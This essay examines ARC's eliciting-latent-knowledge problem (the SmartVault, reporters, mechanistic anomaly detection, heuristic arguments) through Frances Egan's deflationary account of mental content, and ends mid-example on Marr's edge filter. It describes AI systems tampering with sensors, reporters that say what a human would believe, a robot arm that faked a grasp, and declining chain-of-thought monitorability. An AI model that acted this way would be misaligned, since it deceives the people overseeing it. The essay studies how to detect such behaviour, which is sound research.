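# Egan's deflationary view of mental content and what a prediction model can be said to know

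## The prediction model, the hidden fact and the demand for an honest report

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. It concerns a trained model that predicts well but leaves out of its predictions a fact that people badly want to know. The problem is whether they can get that fact by asking the model a plain question. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. They assume that the model, in some sense, already knows the fact.

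Philosophers of mind disagree about what would make a claim like that true of anything, including a brain. In *How to think about mental content* (2014), Frances Egan gives an unusually deflationary answer. She argues that computational explanations of the mind rely on mathematical functions, causal structure and facts about the environment, and that we assign meanings to inner states mainly to help ourselves follow the explanation. Her examples come from vision and from how people reach for things, but her conclusion also bears on ARC's problem, which makes sense only if we can meaningfully ask what a model knows.

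### The vault

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and a great many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it. The main part of that system is the *predictor*, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the cameras and other sensors will show. People judge how good such footage looks, and another model is trained to predict their judgements. A search procedure then tries action sequences until it finds one with a good-looking forecast, so the owner doesn't have to understand the actions.

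That last feature makes the system useful, but it also creates the problem. One sequence of actions may swap the diamond for a convincing fake. Another may let a thief put a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of an untouched room. In both cases the predicted footage looks fine, the judges approve, and the SmartVault carries out the plan. This can happen without anyone building in malice, because the search looks for footage that people like, and a plan that lets the diamond be stolen can still produce such footage.

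Why not install more cameras? Christiano and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but a sophisticated enough plan could get round the new ones as well, and the owner would end up in an arms race with his own security system. They would rather ask the predictor what is going on. Their reason for thinking it could tell us runs roughly like this. A camera with a screen in front of it no longer follows events in the room, so a predictor that took no account of the screen would get the later footage wrong. The predictor gets the footage right. So it "knows" about the screen. (The quotation marks are theirs, at least to begin with.)

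This argument is decent for the tampering but weaker for the theft. Once a fixed picture covers the lens, the footage will show a diamond whether or not anyone takes the real one, so a predictor could forecast the footage correctly without computing whether the diamond is taken. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robber rigs the camera before it is settled whether the theft will go ahead, though they use it to make a different point. For most of their discussion they assume that the predictor does track the diamond, and that assumption is harmless for now.

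The matter has some practical importance in 2026 because the easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported lower monitorability than for the previous model and called for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to further decline as models scale, though it relies on imperfect proxies.

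### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious first attempt is to train a *reporter*, ARC's term for a system that answers human questions using the predictor's internal states. People can supply correct answers only for cases where they can tell what happened. To produce such cases, a weak AI runs the vault for a while, clumsily enough that anyone can see what it is doing. People label the results and train the reporter on those labels, hoping it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder to follow.

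To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables ("is the diamond in the room?", "what is the voltage on this wire?") with arrows showing which depend on which. Given values for the observed variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. They concede that any real model will be far messier. But a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and it would be odd for a good training method to fail on such a simple one.

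The person's net and the predictor's net need not contain the same variables. The person may have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor may have one for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter would find the diamond among those points and work out which of the person's values applies. ARC uses the term *direct translator* for a reporter like this, which says what the predictor knows.

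A reporter could also ignore nearly everything the predictor computed, use only the footage and the actions to calculate what a person watching would believe, and give that as its answer. This reporter is called the *human simulator*.

Training does not separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Let v be the footage and actions in a given case, z everything the predictor computed about that case, and h(v) the answer a careful person gives after watching v. The human simulator outputs h(v). The direct translator outputs t(z), where t is the dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's. The labels come from people watching footage, so every label is h(v), and the human simulator makes no mistakes in training. The direct translator also makes none when t(z) = h(v), which holds wherever the person and the predictor both have the facts right, as they do on the easy cases.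 If the person makes even one mistake, training penalizes the translator for being correct and does not penalize the simulator.

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only in cases like the theft. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later write-up of proposals from outsiders, compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Both reporters answer yes when the diamond is in place. If the diamond is gone but the footage is unchanged, the human simulator still answers yes and the direct translator answers no. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more could favor the direct translator, since its answers change with the world even when the footage stays the same, but it would also reward a reporter that varies its answers at random.

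### Builder and breaker

ARC generally works on the problem through exchanges like this one. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a predictor that training might produce and a bad reporter that would do well when trained on top of it. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is incoherent or that the method would still produce the good reporter. If neither argument succeeds, the builder needs a new proposal.

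For example, suppose a person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people watching, and then labels the footage herself. She knows what she did, so her labels will be right in cases where an observer's would be wrong, and a reporter that copies the observer is now penalised. The breaker responds with a more capable simulator. Say the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9 while the observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that checks all hundred matches all the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

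We could also penalise complicated reporters. This may well favour the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a dictionary, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor while the model of the person stays the same size, so past some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two and the penalty favours it instead.

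The breaker's bad case need not be likely or resemble any existing model. Under the *worst-case requirement*, a reporter must reveal what the predictor knows for every predictor training might produce, so one clear counterexample defeats a method. Christiano and colleagues defend this requirement on two grounds. First, a method that works on today's systems may stop working soon after systems outstrip people in important domains, perhaps with no warning and little time to find a replacement. Second, the players can reject a bad idea on paper much faster than they could by running experiments. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to try, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy its researchers had thought of.

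For a wrong answer to count as a counterexample, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. Without the last requirement, the builder could not win, because any predictor will be ignorant of something and no reporter can pass on what the predictor never worked out. So each successful counterexample includes a claim about what a machine knows, and the verdict on the training method depends on that claim.

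Christiano and colleagues judge whether a model knows a fact by informal signs, such as an internal feature that tracks the fact and helps the model predict. They offer no definition and leave the final say to human judgement. They think this is enough for now because the failures found so far are blatant, and if researchers ever get as far as arguing about whether a model *really* knew, they will already have made a lot of progress. They also restrict themselves to plain questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and exclude questions such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

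This seems a sensible policy for deciding what to work on next, but it is less suited to a requirement that covers every predictor training might produce. The same authors say they worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's inner workings may not contain anything a person would recognise as a concept. The assumption that "we can recognise knowledge when we see it" is hardest to rely on in those cases.

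### The adding machine

Egan approaches these questions through a much simpler device, and begins by distinguishing vehicle from content. The *vehicle* is the physical state that has the causal effects, and the *content* is what that state is said to represent. For example, a numeral on a display is a vehicle and can light up pixels, unlike its content, the number it stands for.

According to Egan, a physical system computes addition if and only if its types of physical state can be mapped to numbers so that, whenever the system goes into the state mapped to n and then into the state mapped to m, this causes it to go into the state mapped to n + m. For example, suppose that state p₁ followed by state p₂ causes state p₃, and that we map these states to 2, 3 and 5. If the same mapping works for every other such triple, the system adds.

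The states p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the vehicles, the numbers are the contents, and Egan calls the mapping that connects them an interpretation function. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes the vehicles as the result of grouping many physical states into a more abstract causal structure, much as slightly different voltages in a chip all count as a 1.

More than one mapping works. If we assign each state twice its old number, the transitions still mirror addition, because 2n + 2m = 2(n + m). If we instead assign each state the number 2 raised to its old number, the same transitions mirror multiplication, even though the machine hasn't changed, because 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, which is the principle of the slide rule.

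Egan writes that "mappings are cheap". Many philosophers agree and conclude that genuine representation also requires a natural relation between a state and the thing it is about. Perhaps the thing regularly causes the state, or evolution selected the state for responding to it. Egan doubts that any such relation singles out one content. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* says that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. On her account, the content we attribute depends partly on what we want to explain, which is why she calls everyday talk of content a gloss. She is not sceptical about the vehicles. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies take her to hold that these are real parts or processes of the brain, and they find this hard to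 combine with her view of content.

The direct translator in the vault example resembles the mapping in the adding machine example, since it maps a predictor's internal states to claims that people understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) more or less describes it this way. *ARC's first technical report*, the notice announcing the 2021 report, gives the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says the search assumes that the predictor's net and the person's net both reflect some underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them.

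But the human simulator also supplies a mapping, and so do any number of reporters that nobody would want. ARC needs the direct translator to be the *right* one, in a sense that doesn't depend on our having picked it. On Egan's view, the predictor's states still cause its forecasts, and some of them may still differ according to whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The diamond's location doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so "no" is still the true answer to the owner's question. But Egan's view casts doubt on the step from those facts to the claim that the predictor *knows* the diamond is gone. If we assign content to inner states for our own purposes, there may be no fact about what the predictor knows for a reporter to reveal or withhold.

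## The view that explanations of a model's predictions show what it knows

Suppose that a pattern of activity appears in the predictor whenever there is a screen in front of the camera. One person translates the pattern as "the camera is blocked" and another translates it as "it is Tuesday". If mappings are as easy to construct as Egan says, we need a reason to prefer one translation, and we would naturally look for it in what the pattern does. If the predictor gets the later footage right because this pattern goes along with screens, then the explanation of its success involves screens rather than Tuesdays.

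*Explanation-based machine knowledge* is the proposal that the explanation of a model's predictions determines what the model knows. Much of ARC's work since 2021 relies on something close to this, though its researchers don't offer it as a definition. The proposal is appealing because the causal relations inside a network don't depend on who is interpreting it, so an explanation might single out the direct translator without our picking it by hand. And if a computer can find and check the explanation, nobody has to trust the network's own answers.

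### Seven signs that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knew better than it answered, which is what a breaker has to show. They write M for the model, x for the input, Q for the question, A for the answer M gave and A′ for the better answer. In the vault, Q might be "Is the camera showing the room?", with "yes" for A and "no" for A′. The features are these:

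1. Q is plainly about something in the world, Z (here, whether anything is blocking the camera), and its meaning is just as plain in the training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. M understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It would answer Q correctly where people can judge Z correctly, if doing so lowered its loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce).
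5. Z matters to the loss. The best output depends on Z, and the outputs would compare very differently if Z were different.
6. Some feature of M's computation robustly correlates with Z, and this correlation causes M to achieve a lower loss.
7. On x in particular, M's output gets a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than in a counterfactual world where A is better. It does so because of that same feature.

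The conditions about language and observable effects rule out innocent explanations, such as the model taking "the room" to mean the corridor. The conditions about loss connect the fact to the model's success, and the causal one matters most, because a large network contains many correlations that its predictions don't depend on. Suppose thieves always switch off the corridor lights before they put up a screen, and some unit in the predictor responds to those lights. The unit correlates with screens, but if later stages never use it to forecast the vault footage, it gives us no reason to say the predictor knows about the screen. Suppose instead that a unit is high when there is a screen, and later stages use it to forecast a still picture rather than one that follows events in the room. Scrambling this unit so that it varied regardless of screens would make the forecasts worse, so its correlation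 with screens helps explain why the predictor forecasts well.

The list also gives a sensible result for the theft behind the screen. Since the footage there doesn't depend on the diamond, the predictor's loss doesn't either. The counterfactual condition therefore fails for the question "Is the diamond there?" and holds for "Is the camera showing the room?" On this evidence we could accuse a reporter of hiding the screen but not of hiding the theft. That may be enough for the owner, since a "no" to the question about the camera is reason to reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues ask for little more. They want to distinguish the ordinary reason that things look fine from anything else that would produce the same footage, and they don't require a detailed account of the alternative.

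They leave the final say to human judgement and attach some large caveats. They don't take the seven features to be necessary for knowledge, and they don't know how to define or test for the features in an arbitrary case. They can also imagine a breaker producing a case in which M has all seven features but intuitively still doesn't know, which suggests that the features aren't sufficient either. So rather than defining knowledge, the list collects evidence that most people would find persuasive.

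The list is also hard to use in the cases where the owner most needs it, because he can't determine Z in them, and we can check that a feature correlates with Z only where we know Z. He would have to find the feature in cases he understands and then check whether it still plays the same role in cases he doesn't.

### The normal reason

An appendix to the 2021 report already contained a rough version of this idea. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably be there at minute 11, and a good reporter's answers should fit that expectation. There might be a short explanation of why the direct translator's answers fit it. Perhaps one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and the two are strongly connected. The human simulator's answers would fit it for a different reason, because the simulator searches for a story that a person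 would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use these different reasons to tell the reporters apart. They said this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but admitted that they couldn't yet say what a reason was.

Within a year the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on almost nothing else. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, sets out the revised approach. The owner gathers cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is still there. The predictor's forecasts in these cases follow a very specific pattern: millions of pixels make up a diamond, different cameras show consistent views of it, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. Something about the predictor's weights must explain this pattern, and π stands for that explanation. When a new forecast also shows a safe diamond, the owner asks whether π covers it too.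 If it doesn't, he treats the plan as suspect. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the general name for testing whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same reasons as its outputs on trusted inputs.

π has to be about the network and not about its history. We could say that the predictor forecasts stable diamonds because training pushed it to match a world in which diamonds are stable. That is true, but it doesn't help the owner, because training also pushed the predictor to match a world in which people put screens in front of cameras. What he needs is an account of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern. The account may differ from one predictor to another. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, while a more complex one might simulate light bouncing off atoms, so that persistence is a distant consequence of the physics.

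If the predictor simulates physics, π is roughly the explanation that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built a match, so π doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to a screen either, because the camera is no longer picking up light from the diamond. It fails even for a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. The Alignment Research Center suggests that we could plausibly define an action as "not stealing the diamond" if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

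The explanation-based view looks most attractive here. It doesn't require anyone to find the neuron that means "diamond" or to translate the predictor's variables into ours. If the predictor arrives at the tampered footage by a different mechanism, its computation differs from the ordinary case, and it seems natural to say that the predictor knows this case isn't ordinary. If every explanation that suffices for the trusted cases also covers the new one, it is hard to see what hidden knowledge the predictor could have about it.

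A less demanding test for the same purpose would record the network's internal activity on trusted inputs and raise an alarm when activity on a new input looks unusual. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's work, gives two reasons why this may fail. The test treats every direction of variation in the activity as equally important, though some may hardly affect what the model does. The sign of abnormal behavior may also be a complicated function of the activity that a simple test would miss. Neyman's alternative is to find the features that causally explain why the model does well on the trusted inputs (one might be the product of three activations) and use only those to predict how well it will do on the new input. If these features predict the model's success, it is behaving normally, but if it succeeds and they don't predict it, something else must be responsible.

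The kind of failure he has in mind has already occurred on a small scale. OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover in front of the camera so that it only appeared to do so. A second camera would have been enough to reveal the failure.

### Gliders

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) candidate for an explanation is the *heuristic argument*, an estimate that presumes quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them, and that can then change. ARC doesn't require a proof, since nobody expects to prove from the weights of a complex network that diamonds tend to stay where they are. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* goes through an example small enough to follow.

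The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that re-forms one cell further along a diagonal every four steps if nothing interferes.

Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and don't know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% of steps, or one in a million. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing what it is made of. Then they train a model on the readings, and it reproduces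 this higher rate. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two cells.

The crudest attempt to explain why this model produces the excess treats all cells as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, it predicts that about 5% will be alive after one step, 0.75% after two, and fewer with each later step. These predictions soon become inaccurate. The bigger problem is that it implies that A and B are unrelated, so it leaves the excess unexplained.

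A better argument takes gliders into account. The random start has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at any given cell, and the path ahead of it is probably clear. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it covers the 25 cells from A to B in 100 steps. The pattern should therefore turn up on roughly 0.004% of steps, forty times the rate expected by chance. This simple mechanism accounts for a good part of the excess, though the predicted rate is still less than half of what the scientists see, partly because the argument ignores gliders that form later.

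The argument also gives us a test for new cases. It relies on the five cells appearing and nothing getting in their way. When A fires and then B, we check whether both of these happened in that run. If so, it was a glider. Otherwise, it was a coincidence or something else. For a model this simple, the scientists could read the argument and work out what a glider is. The Alignment Research Center wants a check that a computer can do without anyone understanding the argument, because people may not be able to understand models with trillions of parameters.

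I think most people would agree that there are gliders in this model, although its program is written only in terms of cells and neighbours. We supplied the word "glider", but the five cells would produce the excess whatever we called them. This example is easy, though, because the model simulates the world it predicts, so a glider in the model moves just as a glider outside it does. A trained network may contain nothing that corresponds so closely to the things in the world it predicts.

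### Which reasons count as good

A complete explanation of the excess would include more than gliders. Some firings are coincidences, and a very few might come from an "acorn", a different pattern of cells that spreads as it grows. If π lists every mechanism that ever contributes, it will cover every new case and the test will detect nothing. In the vault, even carefully chosen training cases may include a little tampering that nobody noticed, so a complete explanation of why the diamond looks safe would include tampering too.

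The owner can't just delete the bad reasons, because they are unlabeled steps in an enormous argument about weights. But he may be confident that they account for only a small share of his training cases, and the Alignment Research Center's rule relies on that confidence. He chooses a number ε larger than the share due to bad reasons. A set of reasons is *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the training cases, since for all he knows, these could be all the good reasons there are. The score for a new case is the smallest amount of it that any plausibly good set explains. If even one such set fails to explain why the diamond looks safe this time, he treats the plan as suspect.

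In the simplest version, N separate reasons never operate together, and they produce the effect with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if the probabilities of the reasons in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

For example, if the diamond looks safe in 10,000 training cases and ε is 0.002, a plausibly good set has to explain at least 9,980 of those cases.

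| Training cases | No theft attempted | Theft foiled | Sensors tampered with | New cases the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | Tampering |
| Second mixture | 9,980 | 15 | 5 | Tampering and foiled thefts |

In the first mixture, "no theft" and "theft foiled" together explain 9,990 cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set doesn't explain a new case of tampering, so the rule flags the case. Without "theft foiled", a set could explain only 9,010 cases, which is far too few. Every plausibly good set therefore has to include foiled thefts, so a new foiled theft passes.

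In the second mixture, "no theft" alone explains 9,980 cases, which is exactly enough. The rule still flags tampering, but it now also flags a foiled theft, even though the vault worked as its owner wanted.

When the reasons are separate like these, the rule tests for rarity, because it flags a new case whenever the reason behind it accounts for no more than ε of the training effect. The owner could make the rule work for the second mixture by lowering ε to 0.001, since foiled thefts make up 0.0015 of the cases and tampering only 0.0005. But he doesn't know those shares, and sometimes no value of ε would work. If the training cases had contained six tamperings and four foiled thefts, any ε large enough to flag tampering would have flagged the foiled thefts too. This problem could plausibly arise, because the owner wants a powerful AI that may think of defences nobody has seen before. Such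 defences will be rare or absent in his training cases, so the rule may flag them as well. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method may work too well in this sense.

The rule also depends on how finely we divide the reasons. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view. Each kind then accounts for no more than ε, so the rule treats an ordinary diamond as suspicious.

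The Alignment Research Center describes a worse version. The glider argument can be split using any fact X that is true of the new case and rare in training, such as cell number 33004 being alive. The two parts are "X is true and a glider travels from A to B" and "X is false and a glider travels from A to B". The second part explains nearly all of the training effect but doesn't cover the new case, so the rule flags that case. Since every new case has some rare feature, the rule flags every new case.

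There are two proposed solutions. An argument that mentions X without using it might still count as covering cases where X is different. Or we could start with one argument for the whole effect and only remove parts of it, so that a split on X could arise only if the argument already mentioned X. Both ideas seem reasonable, but neither is worked out. They matter for the larger question because the problem of mappings that are too easy to construct has returned in another form. If what a model knows depends on which explanations cover a case, we need a principled way to decide what counts as a part of an explanation, rather than choosing the parts that give the verdicts we already wanted.

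### Finding the diamond with two sensors

The foiled theft needs a different remedy, because a new and clever defence really does keep the diamond safe, but for an unusual reason. The owner cares that the diamond is safe, however that came about. With one sensor, there seems to be no way to distinguish the diamond's safety from the earlier causes that led to it.

A second sensor may help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, so the owner can check both the plate and the camera. If no one tries to steal the diamond, both sensors look undisturbed because the diamond is safe. If the AI foils a theft, the earlier events are different, but both sensors still look fine because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the diamond's being safe is not a cause of the readings. We can therefore trace the two readings back to their most recent common cause, which in the ordinary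 cases is the diamond's being safe.

The Alignment Research Center turns this into a stricter rule. An explanation must still account for at least 1 − ε of the training effect, which is now that the camera and the plate so often look fine together. It must also explain why the camera looks fine in the new case and, separately, why the plate does. Among the explanations that meet these conditions, we look for the one that explains the least of the *agreement* between the sensors in the new case.

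In a foiled theft, an explanation of the camera's reading must include the step from the clever defence to the safe diamond. It already includes the step from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because the training cases required it. Together these steps explain the agreement, so the rule doesn't flag the foiled theft. In a tampering case, an explanation can include the thief's tampering with the camera and with the plate, but omit that one thief's activity makes the two readings agree. It then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the rule flags the case.

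The same method should help the scientists recognise gliders from a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing them. The original explanation included gliders forming at random at the start, so under the simple rule a gun's gliders would count as anomalies. Under the stricter rule, how the glider formed should matter less than its journey from A to B. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) isn't sure that this will work. Agreement between sensors is a statistical pattern across many cases, and it isn't clear what it means to explain that agreement in a single case. ARC thought it could make sense of this for *cumulant propagation*, a type of heuristic argument that carries means, variances and similar statistics through a computation step by step, but otherwise left the question open.

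The method has some surprising results. Suppose we pick out strawberries by the properties that go together in them, such as the shape, the red colour, the seeds and the flavour. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't, because its properties go together as a result of copying rather than for the usual reason. The post's author first thought this was a bug but later decided it was right. A strawberry that is smashed in transit and then carefully rebuilt is a harder case. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the answer depends on which observations we use to define a strawberry, and that this is up to us. So even if the method works perfectly, people must choose which correlations to start from and how much of them an explanation must capture before the model's workings can determine the rest.

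### Whether anyone could find the explanation

All of this assumes that we have the explanation π. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they cover particular cases. It identifies finding them as the main technical risk.

An explanation of a model's behaviour can be larger than the model, so a simple random search for it during training could take longer than finding the model. In the Game of Life, for example, about 200 bits are enough to state the rules, but the explanation of some correlation might involve a particular arrangement of 250 cells. However, gliders produce a noticeable excess only because the model runs a grid big enough for them to appear by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the model does should come across them about as quickly. ARC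 conjectured that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. At the time, it had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

If the conjecture fails, there may be a worse problem, that no efficient method learns to tell safe plans from tampering even when someone supplies perfect labels for every training case. The Alignment Research Center writes that there would then be a deep sense in which the model doesn't "know" that it is tampering, and that "eliciting" would be the wrong word for what we were trying to do. This adds a condition to the explanation-based view, since a difference somewhere in the computation may not be enough for knowledge if no feasible search could use it. How hard a search is doesn't depend on what we would like to know, so the limit isn't a matter of taste. But a predictor could then forecast tampered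 footage perfectly without knowing, in this sense, that anyone had tampered.

### The programme since 2022

David Matolcsi worked on the plan during a little over a year as a theoretical researcher at ARC, and in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he explains why he became sceptical of it. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. This raises the question of whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could class this case as normal and still class tampering as abnormal. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill. His colleagues thought only something more outlandish would trigger one, but he points out that they had no algorithm whose behaviour they could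 argue about.

By then ARC had another idea for separating tampering from unusual defences, based on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave the cameras inconsistent. If we delete half the steps of a plan to fool the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If we delete half the steps of an honest defence, the thief may get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Matolcsi considers this clever but doubts that it is enough. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and then half of its own plan might have no effect instead of producing a mismatch. And if the thief is the one attacking the cameras, an honest AI that protects all of them would appear to have tampered, because half of its defence would leave some cameras fooled and others not. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution to it. In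 *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC has since recommended Matolcsi's posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved on to a different problem in 2025. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account in which one researcher speaks only for himself, describes the central problem as estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as well as one could by running it on samples. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that for any type of network with random weights, and for any degree of precision, some method can do this. ARC has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, and has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on it. The eventual aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in any test.

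The method must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that the behaviour we haven't seen resembles the behaviour we have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this by asking how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 540 even and 460 odd. Extrapolating from that sample would put even counts ahead by 8 percentage points overall. A mechanistic estimate presumes an equal split and treats the numbers as unrelated to one another, so the 1,000 checked cases don't affect the estimate for the rest. Even counts are then estimated to lead only by the 80 found in the check, out of about a billion numbers. If that is badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which could be added to the argument.

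The successes so far are mostly with random networks, while a predictor that knew anything about diamonds would be full of structure from its training. It is still unclear how to identify and use that structure, and the same researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC also now plans to watch the structure form during training. In its 2022 plan, it ignored how the predictor was trained, on the grounds that the finished weights should be enough to explain what the predictor does. But most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer learns nothing from the code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights could hide its workings like that, no one could recover the explanation from them in any reasonable time.

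Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. The Alignment Research Center researcher writes that nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. He says it is "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

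## Egan's view that content is a gloss on a mathematical explanation

ARC hoped that an explanation of the predictor's forecasts would settle what the predictor knows. Cognitive scientists have been explaining what brains do for decades, so we can look at what their explanations contain. Vision researchers, for example, routinely write that some state of the visual system represents an edge. Egan thinks the explanation is complete before anyone mentions what the state represents. On her view, we add the talk of edges to help ourselves see that the explanation answers our question about seeing.

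Egan states her view most fully in *Deflating mental representation* (2025). Her January 2026 précis of the book reduces it to three claims, which she applies to science, everyday talk about other people and perceptual experience. Two of them, mentioned earlier, are that a representation needs no special relation to the thing it is about and that its content isn't essential to it. The third is that we always have a practical reason for attributing content, because doing so helps us, for some purpose, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

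### Fodor, Dretske and Chomsky

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold roughly the opposite view. They think cognitive science explains what we do by citing states that have content. Fodor adds that such states have their content essentially, so a state meaning "fly" would be a different type of state if it meant "pebble". They also think that genuine representations can be wrong. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they can't misrepresent it. Fodor and Dretske also think that some relation in nature has to fix what each state means, and that we have to be able to describe it without using words like "means" or "refers to", because otherwise we would be explaining meaning by appealing to meaning. Egan calls this set of views hyper representationalism.

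Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, reviews the relations that philosophers have proposed to explain what a mental state means. One proposal is that a state means "cat" because cats cause it. But a large rat on a dark night may cause it too, and so does the cat-shaped pattern on the retina that comes between the cat and the state. Another is that a state means "cat" because evolution gave it the job of indicating cats, but philosophers who hold this view can't agree on the job of even one state in a frog. A third is that inner states represent things as a map does, by sharing their structure, but such mappings are too easy to find, as they were with the adding machine. A theorist can add conditions to rule out the unwanted candidates, but if the conditions become too elaborate, it is unclear why that relation should determine meaning at all.

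Egan says it would be premature to write off these theories. But she notes that scientists go on attributing content without waiting for philosophers to find the relation, and she takes this as a sign that the science doesn't depend on it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky is at the other extreme. He argues that when a vision scientist writes of someone's "representation of a cube", it makes no sense to ask what the representation is *of*. The person may be looking at a real cube or at brief flashes on a screen, or may only be imagining a cube. The phrase labels an inner state by its role in processing, whether or not there is a cube. Chomsky thinks talk of content belongs to the informal presentation of a theory, not to the theory itself. He takes the same view of words like "mistake" and "solving a problem", which he thinks reflect our parochial interests.

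Egan agrees with much of this, including the division between a theory and its informal presentation. But she thinks Chomsky misses what the presentation is for. Vision scientists set out to explain how we see what is where, an ability people can exercise well or badly. A scientist who describes only machinery in the head still has to show that it explains this ability. Chomsky also keeps the word "representation" but drops the thing represented, so the word covers any state between input and output in an intelligent system. Such systems have many kinds of intermediate states, and surely not all of them are representations.

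### Marr's edge filter

Egan's main example comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. According to Marr, one of the first things the visual system does is filter the image on the retina. The filter takes in the light intensity at each point and outputs a measure of how the intensity changes across the image. Specifically, Marr says the filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve, used here to remove noise by averaging each point with its neighbours. The Laplacian then adds up second derivatives, which measure how quickly the rate of change is changing.

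We can see the idea in one dimension and without the smoothing. Take a row of six points that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Subtract each number from the next one, and then do the same with the results:

- Intensities: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50
- First differences: 0, 0, 40, 0, 0
- Second differences: 0, 40, −40, 0

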